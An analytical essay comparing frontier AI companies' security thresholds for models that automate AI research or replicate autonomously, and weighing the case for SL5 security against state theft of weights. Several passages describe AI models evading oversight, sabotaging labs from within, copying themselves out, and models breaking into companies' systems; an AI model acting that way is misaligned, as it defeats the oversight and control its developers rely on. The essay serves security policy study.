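Google and Anthropic recommend roughly SL4, the second-highest level on RAND's scale, for a model that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI says it would halt development of such a model until it had defined adequate security. None of the three sets a security level for a model that can copy itself and survive on its own.

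These positions come from safety frameworks, in which companies list dangerous capabilities and the protection they think each one needs. The table compares Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Google added SL2+ to RAND's scale to mean SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

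| Capability | Google | Anthropic (for the whole industry) | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up AI research | SL3 | Roughly SL4, if progress doubles | "High" standard |
| Fully automating AI research | SL4 | Roughly SL4 | Halt until a "Critical" standard exists |
| Helping small groups make known biological or chemical weapons | SL2+ | Precautions against opportunistic theft | "High" standard |
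| Creating novel biological or chemical weapons | No separate level | Roughly SL4 | Halt until a "Critical" standard exists |
| Cyberattacks | SL2+ | No threshold | "High" standard, then halt as above |
| Autonomous replication | No threshold | No threshold | Under research, no security level |

Only Google clearly calls for stronger security for research automation than for any other capability. Anthropic recommends the same level for research automation as for novel biological and chemical weapons, even though people making those weapons would still need a laboratory. OpenAI applies one standard to all three areas it tracks. The companies therefore agree that research automation needs strong security, but not that it needs more than any other capability.

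### Google's reasons

Google has two thresholds for AI research. A model reaches the lower one when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the higher one when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost.

Google recommends SL4 for the higher threshold despite the "substantial innovation costs". It argues that a thief with "adequate computational resources" could soon reach capabilities far more powerful than any others in the framework, and that defenders might have no effective response. Google thus treats compute as necessary for the thief, but it doesn't discuss whether anyone could withhold it.

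For the lower threshold, Google stops at SL3 because it expects the acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". Someone who steals only the weights does not get those systems.

Google argues for weaker security around weapons capabilities because the people who would gain most from the model's help have low to medium resources, and it thinks they are unlikely to mount the kind of attack that SL3 is designed to stop. A model that can do research is most useful to an actor with many chips, such as a major state, which is also likely to be good at stealing it. On this reasoning, security should match the abilities of the thieves who could use the model, whatever other barriers remain.

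That argument is weaker if the thief passes the model on. A disgruntled employee or a state could publish the weights, and amateurs who could never have stolen them would then have a copy. Google acknowledges that a leak could be highly damaging but still recommends SL2+.

Google also recommends SL2+ for cyberattack capabilities, the category that comes closest to covering a stolen autonomous agent. It accepts that well-resourced states might want a model with these capabilities, but expects automated defenses and changes in society to limit the harm after a theft. Defenders can't respond to a theft they haven't noticed, though. Google published this version in April 2026, before the public learned that AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into real companies' systems.

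### Accepting what other companies do

Google can go ahead with a model at any of these thresholds without reaching the recommended security level. It can judge that its security is adequate because it matches or exceeds "the level of security applied to other models with similar capabilities", or it can decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

There is a good reason for the comparison with other companies. Suppose that three companies have equally capable research models, and that each has a 20% chance of losing its weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that a thief gets at least one model is then:

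1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

If one company cuts its risk of theft to 1% while two others stay at 20%, the chance of at least one theft falls only to 37% (1 − 0.8² × 0.99). If all three cut their risk to 1%, it falls to 3%. One company's effort would help even less if the thief picked the weakest target. Google says its recommendations will be effective only if the entire field adopts them.

But the clause could also keep security low everywhere, because it doesn't require the other companies' security to be good enough. If Google and two other companies all protected their research models at SL3, Google could point to the other two to justify SL3 for its own. The clause also makes little sense for a company whose model is well ahead of the rest, since a thief could not get an equivalent elsewhere.

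### How Anthropic's requirement became a recommendation

Anthropic used to impose stricter conditions on itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, used its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and had two thresholds for automated research:

- **AI R&D-4** was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. It required ASL-3 security, which covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and broad, untargeted hacking by states. States that specifically target Anthropic were out of scope.
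- **AI R&D-5** was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress. It required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect against theft by states, and Anthropic expected that it might need even more.

If Anthropic could not meet ASL-3 or find an equally good interim measure, it would delete the weights and pause the training of any model with comparable or greater capabilities. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI policy research organization, traces the commitment to pause to the first version of the policy in 2023.

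In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The security level for automated research is now one of its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

The current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026. A model crosses the research threshold in either of two cases:

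1. It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
2. AI capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, twice as fast as they would have without significant help from AI. Automated research must be a plausible cause, and further acceleration must look likely.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

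The July revision clarified that steady or slowing progress does not meet the second test, even if progress would be much slower without AI. This is a sensible way to detect runaway progress at Anthropic, but it doesn't measure how much a thief would gain. Suppose research becomes twice as hard and AI makes researchers twice as productive. Anthropic would progress at the same pace, but a state that was years behind and still had the easier discoveries to make could speed up a great deal with the stolen model. Google's lower threshold has the same weakness. Anthropic's first test avoids it by measuring what the model can do.

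Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic wants its developer to make a strong argument that theft would not significantly help even "top-tier states" cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". But SL4 is not designed to stop the operations that top states care about most, so Anthropic's aim requires more security than SL4 provides.

Anthropic partly closes that gap by tying the security level to the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime. If the United States and China both joined such a regime, companies would not have to treat either as a threat to the weights. If China stayed out, companies would have to plan for its most capable operations, and SL4 would probably not be enough.

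Anthropic's own commitments at this threshold are different in kind. It promises to:

- fund ambitious research into "unprecedented levels of security against the world’s best-resourced attackers";
- log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behavior by insiders;
- test Claude's behavior and the safeguards around it;
- publish reports on the risks, with review by at least one outside expert.

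None of these is a promise to reach a particular security level. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had launched the planned security research projects.

Anthropic would still delay a model in two situations. If it had clear evidence that no competitor was close to building such a model, it would wait until it could make a strong safety argument or had lost its lead. If it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model was controlling the risk well, it would wait until its own controls were as good. Neither commitment applies in a close race where some companies are careless, which is the more likely case.

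RAND's finding that no organization could yet reach SL5 supports the idea behind the rewrite. A company that promised to stop the most capable states by itself would probably need a government's help to keep that promise. Version 2.2 allowed for a requirement beyond ASL-4. Version 3.4 never mentions SL5, and security beyond SL4 has become a research project. The finding is a less convincing reason for dropping a binding requirement at SL4, because RAND did not describe that level as out of reach.

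Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 essay described the theft of a research model, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. So the old requirement was never as firm as it looked, but Anthropic would have breached its own policy by training a model it could not protect from states. Under the new version, it would not.

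### OpenAI's two thresholds

Under OpenAI's framework, last updated in April 2025, a model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement when its effect, relative to 2024, equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical threshold when it can fully automate AI research. One sign of that would be developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

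When a model reaches High in self-improvement, the only safeguard OpenAI requires is security controls that meet its own High standard. It also requires safeguards against misuse by customers when a model reaches High in biological, chemical or cyber capabilities. OpenAI says it acts at this point because it needs to make progress on large security and safety investments before a model reaches Critical.

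At its Critical capability level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified sufficient safeguards and security controls. This is the strictest of the three companies' promises on paper, but also the vaguest, because OpenAI has not said in advance how strong the security must be. It could meet the wording of the promise by setting a standard that its existing systems nearly meet.

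OpenAI's handling of cyberattack capabilities suggests how a halt might work. On August 7, 2026, it determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. The company also put its largest planned run on hold and stopped many other jobs until they met new security requirements. Some work on Astra continued under the stricter controls.

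On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and announced stronger safeguards. So the rating slowed development for some weeks and led the company to improve its security, but did not stop work on the model altogether. OpenAI also said in August that it would revise the framework. The company might face stronger commercial pressure to continue after a Critical rating for self-improvement, since the model would be speeding up its work.

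### Autonomous replication

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a threshold for models that could replicate and adapt on their own. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced it with a checkpoint that led only to more testing and faster preparation. It said it had wanted a threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that the abilities it first considered did not call for ASL-3 security. The current thresholds include neither the original one nor the checkpoint.

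OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. It had tracked replication as part of a category called model autonomy, but it then made self-improvement its own category and moved replication to a list of research subjects, because the threat models were not yet mature enough. Its definition of replication includes models that replicate when instructed to, so it would cover a stolen agent. The listed response is to start tracking the capability, which would come before any security requirement.

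Google has no threshold for self-replication either. It tracks whether a model understands its situation and can evade oversight well enough to undermine human control, but recommends no specific security level for such a model. It notes that protecting the weights against thieves also makes it harder for a model to copy itself out of the company's systems.

Models were still poor at copying themselves when Anthropic and OpenAI made these decisions, but Claude Opus 4.6 has since set up a working copy of another model in 81% of its attempts on easy targets. OpenAI's cyber thresholds partly cover this risk, because an agent that spreads by breaking into machines would probably cross them, but an agent that earned money and rented its own servers might not. The companies' frameworks therefore offer little support for using the strictest security to prevent the theft of agents.

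### Which thresholds the newest models have reached

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical weapons. Astra is also the first model released outside OpenAI to reach High for self-improvement, a level the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach. In its announcement, OpenAI limited this claim to models released "externally", so an unreleased model may have reached High earlier. If so, a thief inside the company's network could steal that model instead.

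Anthropic reports lower levels for its own models. In September 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 was still well below the company's human researchers and engineers and that the risk from automated AI research was low. It found that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. For the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic said METR's outside testing was consistent with its own conclusion about research.

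OpenAI's High threshold requires a model to act as a good assistant to every researcher, while Anthropic's requires it to replace all of them or double progress. The same model could easily meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's, so the companies' ratings don't show that OpenAI's model is the better researcher.

Google DeepMind said in October that its progress had not accelerated significantly, which suggests that its models had not reached Google's lower research threshold. A model could therefore write most of a company's code without triggering more than SL2+ from Google, or SL4 from Anthropic.

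Companies also have trouble showing that a model is below a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out the AI R&D-4 threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this.

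In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects a company to change or get around a threshold if its model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects companies to act when a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. If he is right on both points, the security around a research model will depend more on the judgment of the company's leaders at the time than on the published thresholds.

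### The security actually in place

Companies publish far less about the security they have achieved than about the security they recommend. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections. Under its 2025 definition, these cover roughly the attackers in RAND's SL3, with the large exception that they are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic defined these as people who have access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

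Anthropic left out those employees because it thought the danger from AI R&D-4 came mainly from AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which made theft less important. That may be reasonable for a model that can do only entry-level research, but it would be hard to defend for one that could replace the whole research staff.

Anthropic published a list of planned ASL-3 controls in 2024. Employees would have only temporary access to weights, after giving a reason and getting a colleague's approval. Security staff would sweep offices for listening devices and plant fake model weights to catch intruders.

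OpenAI says it now isolates jobs that run untrusted code and has designed its networks so that breaking into one job or service does not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. If automated monitors flag a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI introduced these measures mainly to contain its own models, but isolation and monitoring can also obstruct a thief.

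Google tests its defenses with simulated attacks and says its security may often exceed the levels it recommends. It aligns itself with the goals of RAND's levels rather than the specific measures RAND lists for each, so an outsider cannot use those measures to establish which level Google has reached.

No leading company appears to have publicly claimed SL4 security for its weights. If one of them found now that its model could automate AI research, it would probably have to upgrade its security while already holding the model. Such an upgrade can be disruptive. In August, more than a week after OpenAI judged that Astra might be Critical, many of the company's research jobs were still waiting to move to systems that met the new requirements.

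## Is the lack of other barriers a good reason to demand the highest security?

The lack of other barriers is only part of the case for requiring SL5 for a model that automates AI research, because a major state faces few other barriers to using almost any stolen model. The rest of the case is that a model that automates research may be the main thing the state is missing, and that SL5 is the only level meant to stop the state's top-priority operations.

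### Comparing the expected harm

The argument compares how much harm different thefts would cause on average:

expected harm = chance of theft × chance that the thief gets past the remaining barriers × damage

The example below compares a model that gives expert help with nuclear weapons, one that does the same for biological weapons and one that automates AI research. The numbers are invented, and the damage is on an arbitrary scale.

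| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft within two years | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of getting past the remaining barriers | 1% | 20% | 50% |
| Damage | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Expected harm | 0.5 | 10 | 25 |

The research model's expected harm is 25, which is 50 times the nuclear model's 0.5, and that ranking is hard to overturn. If a shortage of chips stopped nine in ten thieves instead of half, the research model's figure would fall to 5. If the damage were 10 instead of 100, it would fall to 2.5. Both changes together would lower it to 0.5, the same as the nuclear model's.

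Either change alone would put the research model below the biological one. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the estimate of damage, the number people know least about. Past pandemics give some idea of what a biological attack could do, but a stolen research model might only help a rival catch up by a few months, or it might lead to AI that nobody can control.

A high expected harm doesn't justify SL5 unless SL5 would prevent enough of it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, uses "state-proof" for security that would probably (80–90%) defeat a top-priority Chinese attempt to steal the weights over two years. He considers this roughly equal to SL5. If SL5 cut the chance of theft from 50% to 15%, it would prevent this much harm from the research model:

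(0.50 − 0.15) × 0.50 × 100 = 17.5

The same calculation gives 7 for the biological model and 0.35 for the nuclear one. If SL5 cost the equivalent of 10 units of damage, it would be worthwhile only for the research model.

Multiplying averages can also understate the danger, because the states best at breaking into a lab tend to own the most chips. Suppose half of the potential thieves have an 80% chance of stealing the model and an 80% chance of being able to use it, and the other half have a 20% chance of each. On average, 34% would succeed at both, but multiplying the two averages gives only 25%.

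### Successor models and permanent copies

Supporters of the argument give two more reasons to worry about research automation. One is that a thief could use the stolen model to train successors with other dangerous capabilities, such as greater skill at virology or hacking, so one theft could lead to several kinds of harm. But building a weapon that a successor designed would still require materials and a laboratory. Cyberattacks and AI development don't require these, so the harm would spread most easily to those areas.

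The thief might also lose control of what the model produces. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a short guide for people who want to work on the problem, includes a scenario in which a state or company steals a self-improving model, runs it without proper safety measures and creates a superintelligence that it can't control. The thief's own country would then be among the victims.

The other reason is that nobody can take back a stolen copy. A thief who lacks chips today can keep the file and wait. A thief with a 10% chance each year of getting enough compute would have a 41% chance of getting it within five years (1 − 0.9⁵). Compute also gets cheaper much faster than enriched uranium does. But a stolen model goes out of date, and after five years something better would probably be free to download. The permanence of a theft matters most in the first year or two, while the model is still far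 ahead of what the thief could get legally.

### Who is asking for it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of the full argument in 2024, in the "Lock Down the Labs" section of *Situational Awareness*. He thought stealing GPT-4 would not help China much. His greatest fear was that China would steal a model that could do research just before AI progress sped up sharply, and so erase the American lead. Both countries would then have to rush, with no time to make the resulting systems safe.

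Aschenbrenner cited an unnamed security expert who thought that even after a crash security program by the AI companies, China could probably steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought getting the chance of theft below 10% would more or less require a government project.

Greenblatt would want SL5 once AI makes AI research ten times as fast. He is less sure that SL5 would be essential if AI only multiplied research labor by ten and other bottlenecks held back progress. Soon after the tenfold speedup, he would also want equally strong protection for the lab's research secrets and against unauthorized use of the model inside the lab. Intruders who secretly ran the model on the lab's servers would not need a copy of the weights or chips of their own, so compute would not be a barrier.

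The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, expects foreign adversaries to prioritize stealing a model that can fully automate research. In a 2026 report, it recommends that American defense, intelligence and standards agencies agree on guidelines for SL4 and SL5 and build a prototype in a government facility. A company that found it had a highly sensitive model could move it there.

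The most detailed plan comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that works with AI companies, data-center operators and former officials. It published the first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in spring 2026. A primary intended use is at a lab close to fully automating AI research. The standard is designed to defend against a state-supported attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Its acknowledgments include senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, though this does not mean that either company endorses it.

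### What the draft standard requires

Thiergart and colleagues would put the lab's model development on a network with no outside connections. Inside it, the weights would stay in "weight enclaves", groups of machines that run only software the lab has tested and signed. Each enclave would be in one building, and researchers could not write code interactively inside the enclave. Experiments designed by the model would run in a confined area of the isolated network, away from the weights.

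A physical limit on outgoing data would make the weights hard to steal even if the other defenses failed. The two servers in the earlier example produce up to 4,500 tokens per second, or roughly 18 KB of text. If the enclave's outgoing link were limited to that rate, sending out the 2,000 GB of weights would take about three and a half years.

The limit is less effective for a large enclave. A lab running 40,000 chips in one enclave would need a link with 2,500 times the capacity, which could carry the weights out in about 12 hours. The lab could regain some of the protection by dividing the chips among many smaller enclaves, each with its own limit.

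The buildings would resemble those where governments handle secret intelligence, with shielding against radio signals, double doors that admit one person at a time and, where safety rules allow, no windows. Two people with the highest clearance would have to be present at all times.

### Why companies would have to start early

A company can't put most of the highest security measures in place within a few weeks. Planning and constructing buildings takes years, as does developing new security features for chips. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host computer's processor to isolate their memory, and that commercial chip security isn't designed to withstand physical attacks. Vetting staff takes time too, and the standard leaves open whether private companies can do it well enough without government powers.

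The Task Force therefore wants to make SL5 available by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could switch to it within six months of deciding to. That may be too late, because OpenAI aims to have a true automated researcher by March 2028, according to IFP, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that without a change of course, SL5 will probably arrive after AI companies reach their thresholds for automated research.

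If OpenAI met its target and SL5 became available at the end of 2028, switching to SL5 could take until mid-2029, leaving the model with weaker protection for about 15 months. At the rate of theft in the earlier example, the chance of theft would be about 35% (1 − 0.5^(15/24)). If full automation takes longer, SL5 could still be ready in time. IFP cites a simple METR forecast that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

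Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's 2024 study, wants the government to develop the tools needed for SL5 now and decide later whether to require their use (*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). He wrote in 2025 that if national security required SL5 tomorrow, the United States would still be years away from it. His proposal is easier to defend than an immediate requirement, because much of the burden of SL5 comes from working under it. But not all of the preparation is cheap or reversible. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that some security features have to go in when a data center is built, so companies must decide whether to include them before they know how dangerous their models will be.

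Facilities that only run models could be ready sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 design that engineers could build today with proven technology. IFP reports RAND's cost estimates as $37–50 million for a small proof of concept and $277–345 million for a larger version. If the estimate for the larger version includes the chips, it would cover at most about 5,500 H200s at the earlier price of $500,000 per server. Those chips could run thousands of agents, but they are far too few to train a frontier model.

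RAND also says such a facility's fixed software and limited connections would restrict its use. AI researchers change their software constantly, so a research lab is one of the hardest places to apply the design. A secure data center could store and run a finished research model, but the lab would still need somewhere else to build the next one.

### Why unreleased models are the likelier target

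The strongest models are often unavailable to the public. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have models far more powerful than those they have released, and that some employees want to keep future frontier models inside the companies. The Axios report is based on more than two dozen unnamed sources.

Public results support the unnamed sources on this point, though such sources can exaggerate. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased OpenAI models carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

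A state that had one chance to break in would probably look for a model that a company keeps for its own use. Such a model would be more capable than anything on sale and might lack the usual safeguards. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay on internal models, lists several kinds, including versions that don't refuse requests and versions that developers deliberately trained to misbehave. Some of them may never go through the tests that would trigger stronger security.

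The essay puts the leading companies' security at roughly SL3. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, a restricted model, unauthorized users reached it through a contractor's access. As far as is known, they did not copy the weights, but a top intelligence agency could very likely get further than they did.

Keeping a model internal also makes it easier to protect. A model with millions of customers has to run on many servers connected to the internet, while one that only the lab's researchers use can stay on an isolated network. Thiergart and colleagues expect more of a frontier model's value to come from this internal work, which would make isolation less costly for the business. But the lab still has to isolate the model. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills.

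Anthropic said it had already delayed the first stage of training a recent model to allow for more security. A few days later, Lotz (2026) reported a training delay, probably the same one, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. So at least one company has accepted some lost time for better protection, though SL5 would require much more.

### Don't biological weapons have weak barriers too?

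Karnofsky noted that most people who wanted to make a biological weapon would lack expertise more than materials. IFP adds that AI can supply even some of the practical knowledge people learn in laboratories, while defenders depend more on physical work such as making vaccines. AI therefore helps attackers more. Models can already design working viral genomes and do better than human virologists on questions about laboratory problems. How much this helps beginners is still disputed, and as of mid-2025 researchers had not measured a significant effect.

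Chemical weapons are in between. Many of the ingredients are controlled, and producing and spreading the agent is difficult and dangerous. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo still made sarin and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A chemical agent does not spread from person to person as a virus can, which limits the damage.

States already have laboratories, so a missing laboratory would not stop them from using a stolen biology model. For a major state, the physical barriers are low in every row of this table:

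| What the stolen model does | Main barrier for a small group | Main barrier for a major state | What the model adds for that state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with nuclear weapons | Fissile material | Few, and several states have weapons already | Little |
| Helps with chemical weapons | Ingredients, production and delivery | Few | Little |
| Helps with biological weapons | Laboratory skill | Few, though an outbreak could reach its own people | Some, mainly for novel agents |
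| Automates AI research | Chips for experiments | Fewer chips than a leading lab | Possibly years of progress |
| Acts as an autonomous agent | Few | Few | More cyber operations than its staff could run |

The case for SL5 depends more on what a state would gain from the theft (the last column) than on the other barriers. A state that already has biologists and laboratories would get some help from a stolen biology model, but a state that is behind in AI would gain more from a model that can do research or act on its own, because it has been unable to build one. SL3 or SL4 should keep out the small groups that would benefit most from a biology model.

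This reply fails if the state passes the model on, as does Google's case for weaker security around weapons capabilities. Anyone who thinks the state is likely to do this has a good reason to demand SL5 for biological capabilities too.

The table also gives less reason to require SL5 for autonomous agents. Criminals could run a stolen agent on very little compute, but they are not the attackers SL5 is designed to counter. The argument for going beyond SL4 has to rest on what a major state would do with the agent, or on the risk that the state would let others have it.

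### What if the thief lacks chips or doesn't need to steal?

Tight enough limits on compute would reduce the value of SL5. In the earlier example, if a shortage of chips cut the chance of using the research model from 50% to 10%, SL5 would prevent only 3.5 units of harm instead of 17.5. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China, and that stricter controls on chips and chipmaking machines could raise this to well over 100 times.

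IFP still wants both the controls and better security, because a theft could quickly erase the lead that the controls are meant to protect. The controls take years to reach their full effect, so a lab that relied on a future chip shortage would be exposed in the meantime.

A more serious objection is that other countries may get similar models without stealing them. IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models are about eight months behind the frontier, while Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind. SL5 might therefore protect a lead of only four to eight months.

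How much that is worth depends on how much automated research speeds up progress during those months. If it doubled the pace, the lab would make 16 months of ordinary progress in eight, and a thief with the same model could make part of that progress too. If the pace hardly changed, the thief would gain little that it couldn't soon get for free, and spending billions of dollars to prevent the theft would be hard to justify.

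Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, narrows the lead further. According to a US industry estimate that IFP cites, stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models could add about seven months to the American lead. A company that guards its weights at SL5 but sells the model's answers to anyone still lets others copy some of the model's abilities. But outsiders can't distill a research model that stays inside the lab, so stealing the weights or the lab's secrets may be the only way to copy it quickly.

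Security at American labs could also become irrelevant if someone else published a comparable model. *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes that most known frontier models from China are open-weight and have no protection. IFP is unsure whether Chinese developers will keep publishing models as capable as Claude Mythos. If they published one that could automate AI research, SL5 at American labs would protect only whatever lead those labs still had.

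### Would SL5 cost more than it saves?

Strict security slows research. Staff would wait for approvals, work in windowless rooms without wireless devices and lose easy access to outside software. Under the draft standard, large amounts of data would have to move between enclaves on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

Aschenbrenner replies that keeping 90% of the speed is better than losing the whole lead. But the 10% loss is his assumption, and the answer changes if the loss is much larger. In the earlier example, the state is 12 months behind and advances at a third of the lab's speed, so after a year without a theft, the lab would be 20 months ahead (12 + 12 − 4). In this example, a theft would reduce the lead to zero, and the chances of theft are the same as before, about 29% a year without SL5 and 8% with it.

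| | Lead after a year without a theft | Chance of no theft | Expected lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without SL5 | 20 months | 71% | 14.1 months |
| SL5, research 10% slower | 18.8 months | 92% | 17.3 months |
| SL5, research 50% slower | 14 months | 92% | 12.9 months |

In this example, SL5 is worthwhile if it slows research by less than about 39%. Nobody has published a measurement of the real slowdown, so a trial at one lab would be more useful than further argument.

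A company whose main rivals are other American labs would fall behind them if it alone slowed down by 10%, even though the country as a whole might be better off. Nevo adds that companies bear only a fraction of the harm that a theft would cause, so they will spend too little on preventing one. Both points are reasons to prefer a rule for every leading lab over a voluntary promise by one.

Money is a smaller obstacle. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. IAPS reports that American companies plan to invest hundreds of billions a year, most of it in AI data centers.

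Some people doubt that SL5 would work at all. When Greenblatt set out his view in an online discussion, someone with experience in formal security replied that nothing could protect a file in use that well for two years. The critic expected companies to adopt a weak substitute and treat it as equivalent. RAND, however, says with "high confidence" that its design for running models could protect the weights for five years. The two disagree less than it seems, because RAND's facility would have fixed software and very few connections, restrictions the critic thought companies would refuse.

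*Closing the AI Security Gap* takes a middle position, proposing that companies bring their riskiest internal models to at least SL4 first and ask staff what security burdens they could tolerate. It warns that plans that ignore these burdens will lead to more inaction. The most determined states could still break in at SL4, but a lab might reach it years before it could reach the highest level.

### Secrecy and power

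SL5 could also make dangerous work harder for outsiders to see. The few people with clearance would control the most powerful models, and the company could refuse access to journalists, researchers and perhaps regulators on security grounds. IFP warns that automated research inside one company could widen the gap between its internal models and everyone else's, giving the company great economic power or an advantage in hacking and persuasion.

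The gap can grow without SL5, since companies already keep their best models to themselves and outsiders learn little about them. Strong security also does not have to exclude inspectors. A government could require a lab to give clearance to outside evaluators or to officials who don't report to the lab.

But the two aims conflict. IFP acknowledges that equipment for verifying what a data center does can give attackers and insiders new ways in, and it recommends separate facilities for testing verification and for the highest security. Each inspector is also another person a foreign agency could recruit. If a law required SL5 without specifying who may inspect the data centers, companies would probably favor secrecy.

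### Could threats of sabotage deter a thief?

A state might steal a research model and then be afraid to use it. Barnett and Scher describe a possible arrangement in which countries threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that goes too far. The sabotage could start with cyberattacks or tampering with a rival's models and escalate to destroying data centers or chip factories. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, calls a version of this "mutual assured AI malfunction".

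The threat to damage a thief's data centers would be most credible against a state that ran a stolen model on tens of thousands of chips, because others could find and damage sites that large. It would do little against a small team of agents running on two servers. The victim would also have to know about the theft, or at least see that the thief's research had become dangerously fast. By then the thief might have used the model for months. Terrorists and criminals have no large data centers to threaten, which is partly why Hendrycks and colleagues want strong security for model weights.

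SL5 could even weaken this kind of deterrence. The draft standard aims to protect models from sabotage as well as theft, and it would put the work on isolated networks where rivals could see less of it. A state that could not steal a rival's model or quietly disrupt it might feel pressure to attack the buildings instead. That risk is a reason to combine SL5 with a way for rivals to check what a lab is doing, even though each check makes the lab a little harder to secure.
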